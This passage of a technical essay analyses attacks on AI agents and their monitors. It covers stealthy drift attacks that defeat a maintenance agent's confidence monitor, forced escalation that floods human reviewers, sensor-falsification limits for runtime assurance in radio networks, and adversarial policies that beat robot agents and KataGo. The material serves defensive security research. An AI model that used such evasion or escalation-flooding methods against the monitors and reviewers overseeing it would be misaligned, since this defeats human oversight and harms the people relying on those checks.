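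The first check depends on the engine's history, which isn't on the list. The monitor builds that history from estimates it has accepted, which come from the sensors. An attacker can lower each estimate by slightly less than the tolerance, wait for the false values to enter the history, and then lower the next one further. An idealised attacker who did this caused false alarms in 63.8% of healthy windows, and the monitor didn't escalate before the first harmful order on any engine. The drift takes at least four windows when it starts from the cap.

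Resetting the expected value only at inspections, every 25 cycles, cut the 63.8% to 48.0%. Resetting it every 50 cycles didn't help, because the reference had become too old. An older line of work suggests another remedy. In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, studied attackers who know every threshold and never trigger an alarm. They judged detectors by how much damage such an attacker can do for a given rate of false alarms. A test that looks at each deviation $r_k$ separately allows an error just under the threshold at every step. A test with memory keeps a running total,

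$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta),$$

and once the total reaches the threshold, the attacker can add only the small allowance $\delta$ at each step. On a real water tank, the running total kept undetected attackers from causing an overflow at a cost of about one false alarm every three hours. ConfGuard remembers past estimates but not how far each one missed. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest treating a steady run of falls as a warning sign, but they haven't tested this.

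The same persistent attacker made failing engines look healthy in 22.1% of cases, with or without a monitor. The rate was no higher because this predictor's estimates are hard to raise. The strongest attack typically raised an estimate by 9 cycles but could lower one by 67. Other predictors' estimates may be easier to raise. Basak and colleagues built their pattern to raise estimates, and with changes of at most 1% of each sensor's range, the share of estimates more than 10% too high rose from 28% to 87%.

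### Forced escalation

An attacker who can't get a wrong order past the monitor can still trigger the monitor on purpose. With a pattern designed to do this, ConfGuard escalated 96.1% of cases, so the agent issued almost no orders, right or wrong. This is an example of a general trade-off between safety and availability.

Arunkumar and colleagues put the cost at $43 per decision in staff time, compared with $6.90 for ordinary operation. That assumes somebody handles every case. If cases arrive faster than people can clear them, a failing engine may break down before anyone reviews it, which is what an attacker trying to suppress maintenance wanted.

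*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists denial of service among the threats to any system that relies on human supervisors. In a simulation in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending more cases to a tiring reviewer eventually let more dangerous actions through. Industrial plants had this problem long before AI agents. Staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion there, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from HSE, Britain's safety regulator.

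Forced escalation is at least easy to notice, because a jump from about 3% of cases to 96% across a fleet is very unlikely to be chance. Arunkumar and colleagues propose an alarm on the fleet-wide escalation rate and a limit on escalations per machine, but have tested neither. A limit also requires a rule for the cases above it. If the agent acts on those cases itself, an attacker can use up the limit and then send the false reading they want it to act on. If it doesn't act, those machines get no maintenance orders until someone repairs the sensor feed.

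## How many trusted measurements a radio network needs

ConfGuard compares each estimate with the engine's history because its attacker can alter every sensor. If an attacker can reach only some of the sensors, the others may be enough to reveal the true state, and we can use control theory to calculate how many are needed. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives a precise condition for when a trusted channel makes the untrusted ones harmless to a learned controller in a mobile phone network.

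### One temperature, several thermometers

Suppose $p$ thermometers measure the temperature of a room without error, and an attacker controls up to $q$ of them. The defender doesn't know which. At least $p-q$ thermometers show the true temperature, and at most $q$ can agree on a false one. The true value is therefore certain to win a vote if $p-q > q$, or

$$p > 2q.$$

If one thermometer shows 20 degrees and another shows 80, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. A third thermometer makes it possible to tell, as long as only one of the three is false, because the two accurate ones agree. Tolerating each additional false thermometer requires two more thermometers.

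If the defender knows that a particular thermometer is sound, they can read it and ignore the rest, however many the attacker controls.

### A learned controller with a fallback

A mobile network divides an area into cells, and operators save energy or avoid congestion by moving load between them. O-RAN, a set of industry specifications for radio networks, lets applications from outside developers make those decisions every 10 milliseconds to one second. A learned policy may make these decisions well, but nobody can check in advance everything it might do.

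Al-Eryani analyses a standard remedy called runtime assurance. The learned controller runs most of the time, while a monitor estimates the state of the network. If the state gets too close to danger, the monitor hands control to a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified. Three regions, each inside or equal to the next, define "too close":

- In the trigger region, the monitor lets the learned controller run.
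- From the recoverable region, the fallback can bring the network back to normal without overloading any cell.
- In the safe region, no cell is overloaded.

If the monitor has the true state and switches away from the learned controller in time, the network stays safe whatever that controller does. Earlier versions of this guarantee assumed that the monitor had either the true state or a state estimate with random errors at a known rate, but errors introduced by an attacker have no such rate.

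In the main example, the monitor has eight measurements. Six come from handset reports, which anyone with enough phones can influence. The other two form the trusted channel and are counters that the base station computes itself, such as how much of its radio capacity is in use.

### What the sensors have to show

The model of the network is

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k), \qquad y(k) = Cx(k) + v(k) + a(k).$$

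Here $x(k)$ lists how far each cell's load is from its target at step $k$, on a scale where a deviation of 1 means overload. The matrix $A$ describes how loads change on their own, including spillover into neighbouring cells. The controller's commands are $u(k)$, $B$ gives their effect, and $w(k)$ is outside disturbances. The sensor readings are $y(k)$, $C$ shows which loads each sensor measures, and $v(k)$ is ordinary noise. The attacker adds $a(k)$, which is zero for every sensor they don't control and can be anything for the others.

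A system is observable if the readings over several steps determine its state, so that any nonzero difference $z$ between two states eventually shows up in the readings. A cell doesn't need its own sensor for this, because a change in its load soon affects a neighbour's readings.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out what it takes to recover the state when up to $q$ sensors are false. Every difference between two states must sooner or later show on more than $2q$ sensors:

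$$|\text{supp}(Cz) \cup \text{supp}(CAz) \cup \cdots \cup \text{supp}(CA^{n-1}z)| > 2q \quad \text{for all } z \neq 0,$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables and $\text{supp}$ lists the sensors on which a difference shows at a given step. This property is called $2q$-sparse observability, and it means that the system remains observable after the loss of any $2q$ sensors. For the thermometers, a change in temperature shows on all $p$ of them, so the condition reduces to $p > 2q$.

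No system with $p$ sensors can tolerate $p/2$ or more false ones. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems can tolerate the largest whole number below $p/2$, which is three for eight sensors. Al-Eryani's example tolerates only one because its cells form a perfectly symmetrical ring.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a monitor that may interrupt the learned controller only after the state has left the trigger region. Such a monitor keeps the network safe against every attack on up to $q$ sensors if and only if the network is $2q$-sparse observable. Without this restriction, safety would be trivial, since the monitor could run the fallback all the time.

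Al-Eryani assumes no measurement noise, a monitor that reacts without delay, and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. The attacker can also influence the learned controller, which must be able to push the network into the state that the false readings hide.

The condition is sufficient because only one state can fit the readings with at most $q$ false sensors. If two states did, they could differ only on sensors that are false under one state or the other, which is at most $2q$ sensors. But under the condition, any two different states differ on more than $2q$ sensors. The monitor therefore has the true state, and the ordinary guarantee applies. This step relies on a result that Fawzi and colleagues prove for systems with known inputs, so strictly the disturbance $w(k)$ would also have to be zero or known. The theorem doesn't include this requirement.

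The ring shows why the condition is necessary. Its cells are numbered 0 to 5. Each has a handset channel, and cells 0 and 3, on opposite sides, also have trusted counters. If cells 1 and 2 are above their target load and cells 4 and 5 are below it by the same amount, the extra spillover from cell 1 into cell 0 cancels the shortfall from cell 5, and cell 0's load stays on target. The same happens in cell 3, between cells 2 and 4. The pattern can therefore grow without changing either counter's reading, and it appears only on the handset channels of cells 1, 2, 4 and 5, the same four channels on which Al-Eryani's hidden pattern appears.

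An attacker who controls the channels of cells 1 and 2 uses the corrupted controller to make this pattern grow, and subtracts it from those two channels. Cells 1 and 2 now look normal, while cells 4 and 5 report falling load. Either the network is fine and the channels of cells 4 and 5 are false, or cells 1 and 2 are heading for overload and their channels are false. Both explanations require exactly two false channels. A monitor that may not interrupt a healthy network therefore has to wait, even when the danger is real. More computing power doesn't help, because the readings are the same in both cases.

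The attack fails if the controller can't produce the pattern. When the controller could directly adjust the load in only one or two of the six cells, it couldn't do so, and the network was safe from this attack even though it failed the condition. With three or more such cells, the attack became possible.

### Detecting false readings and correcting them

An attacker who controlled all four of those channels could keep them from disagreeing. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes this kind of attack. A control centre estimates the grid's state $x$ from meter readings, which equal $Hx$ plus noise, and raises an alarm if the readings are far from the values calculated from the estimate. If the attacker adds $Hc$ to the readings, for any chosen $c$, they fit the false state $x + c$ as well as the original readings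 fitted $x$, so no alarm goes off. With $m$ meters and $n$ state variables, an attacker who controls more than $m - n$ meters can always construct such an attack.

In a test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only ten to put a chosen error into one variable. The attacker must also know how the grid is currently configured, which Liu and colleagues say is hard to find out from outside the control centre.

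Their attacker has to control every meter that would register the false change. Al-Eryani's attacker needs only half of those meters, but leaves readings that visibly conflict. The same difference arises with two thermometers, where a false reading is easy to detect but impossible to correct. On the ring, a false state fits all the readings only if the attacker controls at least four channels, so without noise the monitor can detect attacks on up to three channels but can correct an attack on only one.

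### When the trusted counters are enough

So far, any of the eight channels could be false, including the counters. But an attacker with only phones can't write to a counter inside a base station. If only handset channels can be false, the network has to remain observable after losing any $2q$ of them, with the counters always available.

This produces a threshold. If the trusted counters determine the state on their own, the monitor can discard every handset channel, so all of them may be false at once. It is the one sound thermometer again, except that it may take several counters to play its part. For the six-cell ring, the tolerated numbers are:

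| Trusted counters | Tolerated false channels, if any channel can be false | Tolerated, if only the six handset channels can be false |
|---|---|---|
| 2, in opposite cells | 1 | 1 |
| 2, in adjacent cells | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

According to Al-Eryani's abstract, three counters raise the number from two to six. Both figures are for three counters, and the increase comes from assuming that the counters can't be false. Under that assumption, adding a third counter to two opposite ones raises the number from one to six.

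Even the third counter is unnecessary if the first two are in adjacent cells. Opposite counters miss the pattern described above, but no pattern on this ring avoids both of two adjacent cells, so two adjacent counters determine the state. The six in the second row follows from that. Al-Eryani's separate analysis of placement also finds that two are enough.

Placing the counters in adjacent cells works better on this ring than spreading them out. This is because of the ring's symmetry, and another network may need a different layout. The counters have to be placed so that every possible pattern shows on at least one of them. No known method finds the best placement quickly for every network, but a simple greedy method, which keeps adding the counter that covers the most uncovered patterns, found it in all five cases tested.

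The threshold has a precedent in power grids. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proved that protecting a set of basic measurements is both necessary and sufficient to detect attacks like Liu and colleagues'. Dán and Sandberg, in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, put the number at one protected measurement per state variable when operators protect meters individually. By that rule, six cells would need six counters. The ring needs only two because the monitor uses readings from several steps and information about how load moves between cells, whereas the grid calculation uses readings from a single moment.

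Few operators can protect that many meters at once. Dán and Sandberg therefore also look for where to place a limited number of protected devices so that an attacker has to corrupt as many of the remaining meters as possible. In *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks*, Huang, Polycarpou and colleagues (2025) similarly choose which links in a sensor network to encode.

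These results depend on the counters being as trustworthy as the designer believes. A monitor that discards the handset channels has nothing left to check the counters against, and on the ring one false counter out of three could mislead it. A monitor that keeps all nine channels and allows any two to be false would tolerate one false counter, but it could no longer tolerate six false handset channels. The two columns of the table therefore give an operator a choice between allowing for a few false channels of any kind and ignoring the handset channels while trusting every counter.

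### A narrower definition of safety

The monitor needs only enough of the state to tell whether the network is safe. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) studies when sensors can determine a chosen function of the state without determining all of it. Al-Eryani adds an attacker to this problem. If safety depends only on $Hx$, for some matrix $H$, then any two states whose readings differ on $2q$ or fewer sensors must have the same $Hx$.

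The gain depends on what the operator chooses to protect. These figures are for two opposite counters, with any channel possibly false:

| What has to stay within limits | Tolerated false channels |
|---|---|
| Every cell | 1 |
| Three cells, adjacent or alternating | 1 |
| One cell | 2 |
| Two opposite cells | 2 |
| The total load of all six | 3 |

The hidden pattern explains these differences. It leaves the two counter cells on target, so it can't harm an operator who cares only about those. It also leaves the total unchanged, because the excess in cells 1 and 2 cancels the shortfall in cells 4 and 5. But any three adjacent or alternating cells include at least one that the pattern affects, so protecting three cells doesn't help. Protecting one cell helps only if the pattern misses it.

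The higher number comes with a weaker guarantee. A monitor that protects only the total can let cells 1 and 2 become overloaded while the total looks perfect. This is acceptable if only the total matters, as it may for saving energy, but not if customers in cell 1 need to make emergency calls.

Al-Eryani repeated the comparison on 32 networks. Protecting only the total raised the tolerated number in 78% of them, by a median of four, while protecting single cells raised it in 56%, by a median of one. Neither helped in networks whose cells formed a one-way chain.

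### Five monitors under one attack

An operator whose network falls short of the condition still has to choose a monitor. Al-Eryani ran the two-channel attack on the ring with opposite counters, without noise, and compared five:

| Monitor | Largest deviation (overload at 1) | First overload | Switch to fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes one state that fits the readings, which the attacker can steer | 52.9 | step 16 | never |
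| Least squares, a best fit to all the readings | 0.770 | none | step 14 |
| Fail-closed: switches when the readings fit more than one state | 0.228 | none | step 5 |
| Set-valued: switches when any state that fits is outside the trigger region | 0.580 | none | step 13 |
| Set-valued, but with an out-of-date estimate | 18.5 | step 16 | step 18 |

Al-Eryani recommends the set-valued monitor. Without noise, the true state always fits the readings, so this monitor can't miss a real danger. It also let the learned controller run eight steps longer than the fail-closed monitor did.

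The monitor needs readings from several steps to work out the network's state, and the result describes the network at the start of that period. The recommended version projects this state forward to the present. Without the projection, as the last row shows, the switch came two steps after the overload.

The least-squares monitor also withstood the attack, but this is weak evidence that it is secure, because the attack wasn't designed to defeat it. A least-squares estimate is a kind of weighted average, so an attacker who can make one sensor report any number can move the estimate as far as they like.

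The set-valued monitor keeps the network safe but reduces availability, meaning the share of time the learned controller is allowed to run. Al-Eryani describes an attacker who forces a switch by driving the network towards overload, but an attacker can also force one without touching the network, by making the channels of cells 1 and 2 report the overload pattern while the network is healthy. The readings then fit either a healthy network with two false channels or an overloaded one with two other false channels, so the set-valued monitor has to switch. The attacker can repeat this for as long as they like. Al-Eryani's later theorem on noisy measurements implies the same thing, because when the condition fails there is no limit to how far apart the states that fit the readings can be.

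This is another form of the maintenance agent's forced escalation, with a backup controller in place of an overworked reviewer. The operator loses the energy savings or smoother traffic that the learned controller provided, but customers can still make calls.

They can do so only if the fallback works once it takes over. The guarantee specifies what the fallback achieves from a given state, but not which readings it uses. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a controller can stabilise a system using sensor readings when some of the sensors are false, then the state can be recovered from those readings too. So if the monitor can't determine the state, a fallback that depends on the same sensors may be unable to bring the network back. A fixed setting that is safe without readings would avoid this problem, but the simulated network doesn't have one, because deviations can grow by 48% per step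 unless a controller counteracts them.

### Noise, delay and imperfect models

With noisy sensors, it also matters how clearly each difference shows. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, which measures how strongly the least visible safety-relevant change still shows after the loss of the worst $2q$ sensors. Let $\bar v$ be a limit on the total noise during the monitor's observation period. Suppose the monitor switches at a deviation of $\tau$, and the operator wants the learned controller to run undisturbed up to a smaller deviation, $\tau_0$. For the set-valued monitor, this is possible if and only if

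$$\gamma \ge \frac{2\bar v}{\tau - \tau_0}.$$

In one example, $\gamma$ is 0.913, $\tau$ is 0.3 and $\tau_0$ is 0.2. Noise of 0.03 requires a margin of 0.6, which the network has. Noise of 0.1 requires a margin of 2, which it lacks, so attackers could force unnecessary switches. Even then, the monitor never misses a dangerous state as long as the noise stays within its limit.

Checking the margin also helps prevent a misleading count. Operators estimate $A$ and $C$ from data, and a small error breaks the perfect symmetry that hides the pattern. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples, an error of 0.14% raised the apparent number of tolerated false channels from one to three, the maximum for eight sensors, although the real network was as vulnerable as before. In the fitted model, the pattern showed on other sensors, but so faintly that any real noise would hide it. Ignoring margins below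 0.001 brought the count back to one, so a claim that a network tolerates three false channels means little without the margin.

Imperfect models hinder the attacker too. With a 1% error in the attacker's model, the pattern was noticeable on channels outside the attacker's control in 92% of trials. With a 0.5% error, this fell to 76%. Either rate would discourage an attacker who can make several attempts, but wouldn't rule out an attack.

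The assumption of no delay is harder to justify. The control cycle takes between 10 milliseconds and one second, and *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that the monitor gets only part of that, because choosing and carrying out an action also takes time. Al-Eryani's monitor tries every possible set of false sensors, which is too slow to finish in that time. A faster method can calculate in advance how many false channels a network tolerates, but it doesn't speed up the monitor. For a network with 500 cells, the calculation took about three minutes and showed that the network tolerated 125 false channels.

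The attacker may also switch sensors over time. Fawzi and colleagues assume the attacked set stays fixed because taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. This is reasonable for meters in locked substations, but less so when the attacker has hundreds of phones and can use different ones from moment to moment. Al-Eryani reports that switching channels defeats some networks that withstand an attack on fixed channels.

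Most channels are only partly forgeable. For example, a base station may correctly compute an average from reports that an attacker has shaped. Al-Eryani handles this by limiting how far the attacker can push each reading. One version of the example tolerates a push of about 0.13 on every handset channel at once but fails at 1. An operator might find such a limit more useful than a count of false channels, but would have to measure it on a real network.

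### Agents that check each other's messages

A recent proposal for future mobile networks would score each AI agent by how well its reports match what the other agents expect. Al-Eryani built a version with five agents and ran the same kind of attack. Every agent accurately reported what its readings implied, so the reports stayed fairly consistent. No agent's trust score fell below 0.48, even as the network became overloaded at step 16. When one agent gave a wrong report, that agent's score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. The scores can expose a faulty agent, but not false evidence that the agents share.

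Al-Eryani's conclusion that a monitor of this kind tolerates no false channels follows only if the attacker can reach everything the agents read. A set of three thermometers can tolerate one false reading even though nobody trusts any particular thermometer, and honest agents with enough independent sensors could tolerate false readings in the same way.

The proposal recommends connecting at least one agent in each control loop to hardware counters. This is sound advice, but one counter may be too few. On the six-cell ring, a single counter always misses some pattern, and it takes at least two to make the handset channels unnecessary.

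### Three attackers

Al-Eryani distinguishes three attackers who are easy to confuse:

- A truthful attacker owns phones and uses them to create real load or poor signal conditions. Every report is accurate, so this attacker changes $x$ and leaves $a$ at zero.
- A channel attacker falsifies readings by choosing $a$, and may also influence the learned controller.
- An infrastructure attacker has compromised a base station and can change $A$, $B$ or $C$, including what the trusted counters report.

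The theorems cover only the channel attacker. Against the infrastructure attacker, the counters are no longer a trusted channel. Against the truthful attacker, they remain accurate but don't help, because the attacker has created the load they measure.

Al-Eryani argues that runtime assurance still contains the truthful attacker, because the monitor has the true state and can switch to the fallback in time. To test this, the study simulated individual phone sessions arriving at random and added real extra load to one cell. The network stayed safe with up to 2.0 extra sessions per period and became unsafe at 5.0. The monitor switched correctly in both cases, but at the higher load the fallback couldn't move traffic off the cell fast enough.

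The claim therefore holds only up to some load between those two figures. Al-Eryani attributes the failure to the fallback's capacity and not to the monitoring, which is fair, though the effect on customers in an overloaded cell is the same. The test was also mild, because all the extra load was in a single cell. An attacker who also loaded the neighbouring cells would leave the fallback fewer places to send traffic. Even an attacker who can't overload the network may be able to create enough real load to push it out of the trigger region, which turns off the learned controller without any false readings.

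The study also doesn't test an attacker who combines the two methods, although someone with enough phones could both create load and distort reports. This matters most for the networks that seemed safe because their controller couldn't produce the hidden pattern, since phones in the right cells might produce it with real traffic. More trusted counters would reveal that pattern, but stopping the overload would still require a stronger fallback or spare capacity.

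## Game-playing agents that see the true state and still lose

Al-Eryani's truthful attacker can overload a radio network without falsifying any readings. Games are useful for studying this kind of attack because researchers can give a program a perfect view of the game and count how often it loses.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration, with simulated robots, that an agent can see the true state of a game and still lose. The attacker could only control another robot in the same game, whereas most earlier attacks on learned policies had altered the images a policy received.

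### A robot that wins by lying down

They used four two-player games in a physics simulator:

- You Shall Not Pass: a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a line.
- Kick and Defend: a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper.
- Sumo Humans: each of two human-shaped robots tries to stay standing until the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants: two four-legged robots play the same game.

Each robot receives accurate data on the positions and velocities of its own joints, the forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Other researchers had already trained the victims for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against earlier versions of their opponents, which should have made them hard to beat.

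Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent, the adversary, rewarded only for winning. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of the victim's network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, an ordinary blocker beat the runner in 47% of games. An adversarial blocker won 86%, although it never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the runner's losses.

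The attack was weaker where the adversary had less freedom. In Sumo Humans the adversary lost if it fell, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against the other two victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It also did poorly in Sumo Ants, where the victim observes the adversary's joints as 15 numbers, compared with 24 in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues suspect that fewer numbers leave less room for an attack, though the two kinds of robot differ in other ways.

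### The masking experiment

To find out how the fallen blocker was winning, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game, and changed nothing else. The masked runner's choices could not depend on how the blocker arranged its limbs.

| Share of games the blocker wins | Runner sees the blocker | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
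| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Masking almost eliminated the adversary's wins, so those wins had depended on what the runner saw. But the runner's win rate against an ordinary blocker fell from 53% to 22%, because it could no longer steer around its opponent. At these rates, masking raises the runner's overall win rate only if it meets the adversary in more than about 27% of its games.

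Both sides of that calculation are uncertain. Nobody retrained the runner to play blind, and a runner that had practised that way might lose less. But the masked runner faced only an adversary trained against the sighted runner. An adversary trained against the masked runner could look for other ways to win.

The blocker can still affect the runner through physical contact. Let $b$ be the runner's readings of its own body and $c$ the fixed value that replaces the blocker's position. The masked policy $\pi(\cdot \mid b, c)$ is invariant to the blocker's position as long as $b$ stays the same. If the blocker obstructs the runner's legs, $b$ changes, and the runner may fall whatever its policy does. Masking therefore makes the policy invariant to one input but does not provide noninterference.

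A different defence led attackers to use contact in this way. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. They then trained new adversaries against the improved runners. These won at least as often as the original had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues consider this some progress, because the new adversaries could no longer win just by confusing the runner.

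The learned runner did better when it ignored its opponent's position, although an ideal reasoner would never gain by ignoring accurate and free information. The runner had learned to respond to that position in ways that worked against ordinary opponents but failed badly against this one. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that such attacks also transfer between victims, so an attacker may be able to train an adversary without access to the target.

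### KataGo and the ring of stones

The simulated robots played poorly, so a more capable agent might have resisted. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo receives the exact position. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

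The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. During the game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

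They trained a second adversary against the version with this rule, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also worked without the rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
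|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the same method to beat several other leading Go programs.

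### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers set a small share of its practice games to start from positions that contain the ring. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defence:

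| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attackers used some form of the ring. The exception, in the first row, got KataGo to give away two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions then prevented the capture. A human expert could carry out several of the attacks by hand.

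The program trained over nine rounds beat its earlier attackers nearly every time, but it had not learned a general way to judge rings. Attackers could still defeat it by slightly changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it, though people find these variations about equally easy to handle. This is probably because large rings seldom arise when a program plays against itself, so it gets little practice with their many forms.

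Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. The attacker with an 81% win rate needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim, but the victim's total includes learning to play Go. Within the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. The same attacker won only 4% of games when its victim searched 4,096 positions per move. These defences make attacks harder, though none prevents them.

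### Go programs since then

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined both types of network in one program. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' adversary, the mixed network cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. This is a useful improvement against a known attack, but little evidence of how well the network would resist a new one. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, but 78% to one that had trained against it.

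KataGo has since adopted a transformer design. AI Sensei, a company that uses KataGo to analyse games, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The announcement gives no results against rings. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke Jie, a winner of eight major titles, claimed in August 2026 that a player can beat top programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving them nine stones. The article includes no game records, so it is weak evidence that the newest networks still have the flaw.

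### False observations and badly handled situations

A forged comment or a false sensor reading misrepresents the situation to the agent, and authentication can prevent this. KataGo's attacker, like the customer with the empty box, changes the situation itself, by playing legal moves until the board reaches a position that KataGo handles badly. KataGo sees the board accurately throughout, so a digital signature on every move would not stop the attack. It would only prove that the attacker had played those moves.

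A different attack on KataGo did change its input. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which Lan and colleagues made KataGo play badly by adding two moves to the board it was given, so its input contained a move it had never chosen to play. A tamper-proof record of the game would stop that attack, but it wouldn't stop the ring attack, because every move that leads to the ring is really played.

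Masking isn't an option in Go either. The runner could stumble forward without seeing the blocker, but a program can't play Go if it ignores its opponent's stones. The same problem can arise outside games. Gleave and colleagues point out that a trader can't change other people's orders in a market's data feed but can place genuine orders that appear there. An automated trading agent has to respond to orders, so someone who knows how it responds may be able to place orders that make it trade badly.

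### Is this only poor play?

One could object that KataGo lost because it played badly, which has nothing to do with security. The program had all the information it needed, and a better player would have won. Every Go program must have some weaknesses, since no computer can play perfectly.

The objection is right that the remedy is a better policy rather than a better-protected input. But the usual measures of competence don't show how an agent will perform when someone else chooses the situations it faces. If a program misjudges one position in a million, ordinary opponents will almost never benefit, but an attacker who can steer the game towards that position may benefit every time.

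Recent matches against KataGo show how much the two measures can differ. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage. He had asked for it because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. The researcher who used the ring against an earlier KataGo had given the program a nine-stone advantage.

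Game theorists measure the worst case with exploitability. For a fixed victim $\pi_v$ in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is

$$e(\pi_v) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_v) - v^*,$$

where $u$ is the attacker's average payoff with policy $\pi_\alpha$, and $v^*$ is what the attacker would get if both sides played perfectly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes a similar measure exactly for its test games, and warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, far too many for an exact calculation. A trained adversary gives only a lower limit.

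Subtracting $v^*$ matters because some situations are bad for any agent. For example, a pedestrian who steps into the road can make even a perfect driver stop. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses this problem in cooperative games, where an attacker can ruin any partner's score by refusing to help. Such sabotage doesn't expose a flaw in the partner, so the paper's method trains attackers that can't rely on it and have to find real weaknesses.

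Developers can also search for bad situations without training an opponent to play whole games. MADRID, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for settings that a fixed policy handles badly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that predict the next move in a board game. One of its attackers always plays the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. Ordinary code could reject the illegal reply, much as the passing rule stopped KataGo's first adversary. The ring is harder to deal with because every move KataGo makes while losing to it is legal, and many would be sensible in another position.

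All the victims in these experiments also had fixed policies, so an attacker could practise against a copy for as long as necessary and then use the same trick in every game. A human player would probably grow wary of rings after losing to one. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while attackers are still learning to beat it, but they haven't tested this.

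## How to state the attack surface that remains

If a shop says that its refund agent is "secure against prompt injection", a tester has nothing definite to try. When a customer gets an undue refund with an empty box, the shop can reply that this wasn't prompt injection. A claim that a stranger could show to be false has to state:

1. The protected decision, and what counts as getting it wrong.
2. Every input that affects the decision, including any that reach it through memory, a joined table or another agent.
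3. Who can influence each input, by which route and at what cost.
4. Each endorsement, meaning what untrusted information may affect the decision and after what check.
5. The harmful actions an attacker can still reach.
6. The components whose compromise would void the claim.
7. What an attacker can do to availability, for example by forcing every case to a person.

The details depend on the system. For the radio network, the attacker's power is the number of corrupted sensors. For COBRA, the harm an attacker can cause includes misuse of the site the user is already on, if that site has no description.

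### Writing down the exception

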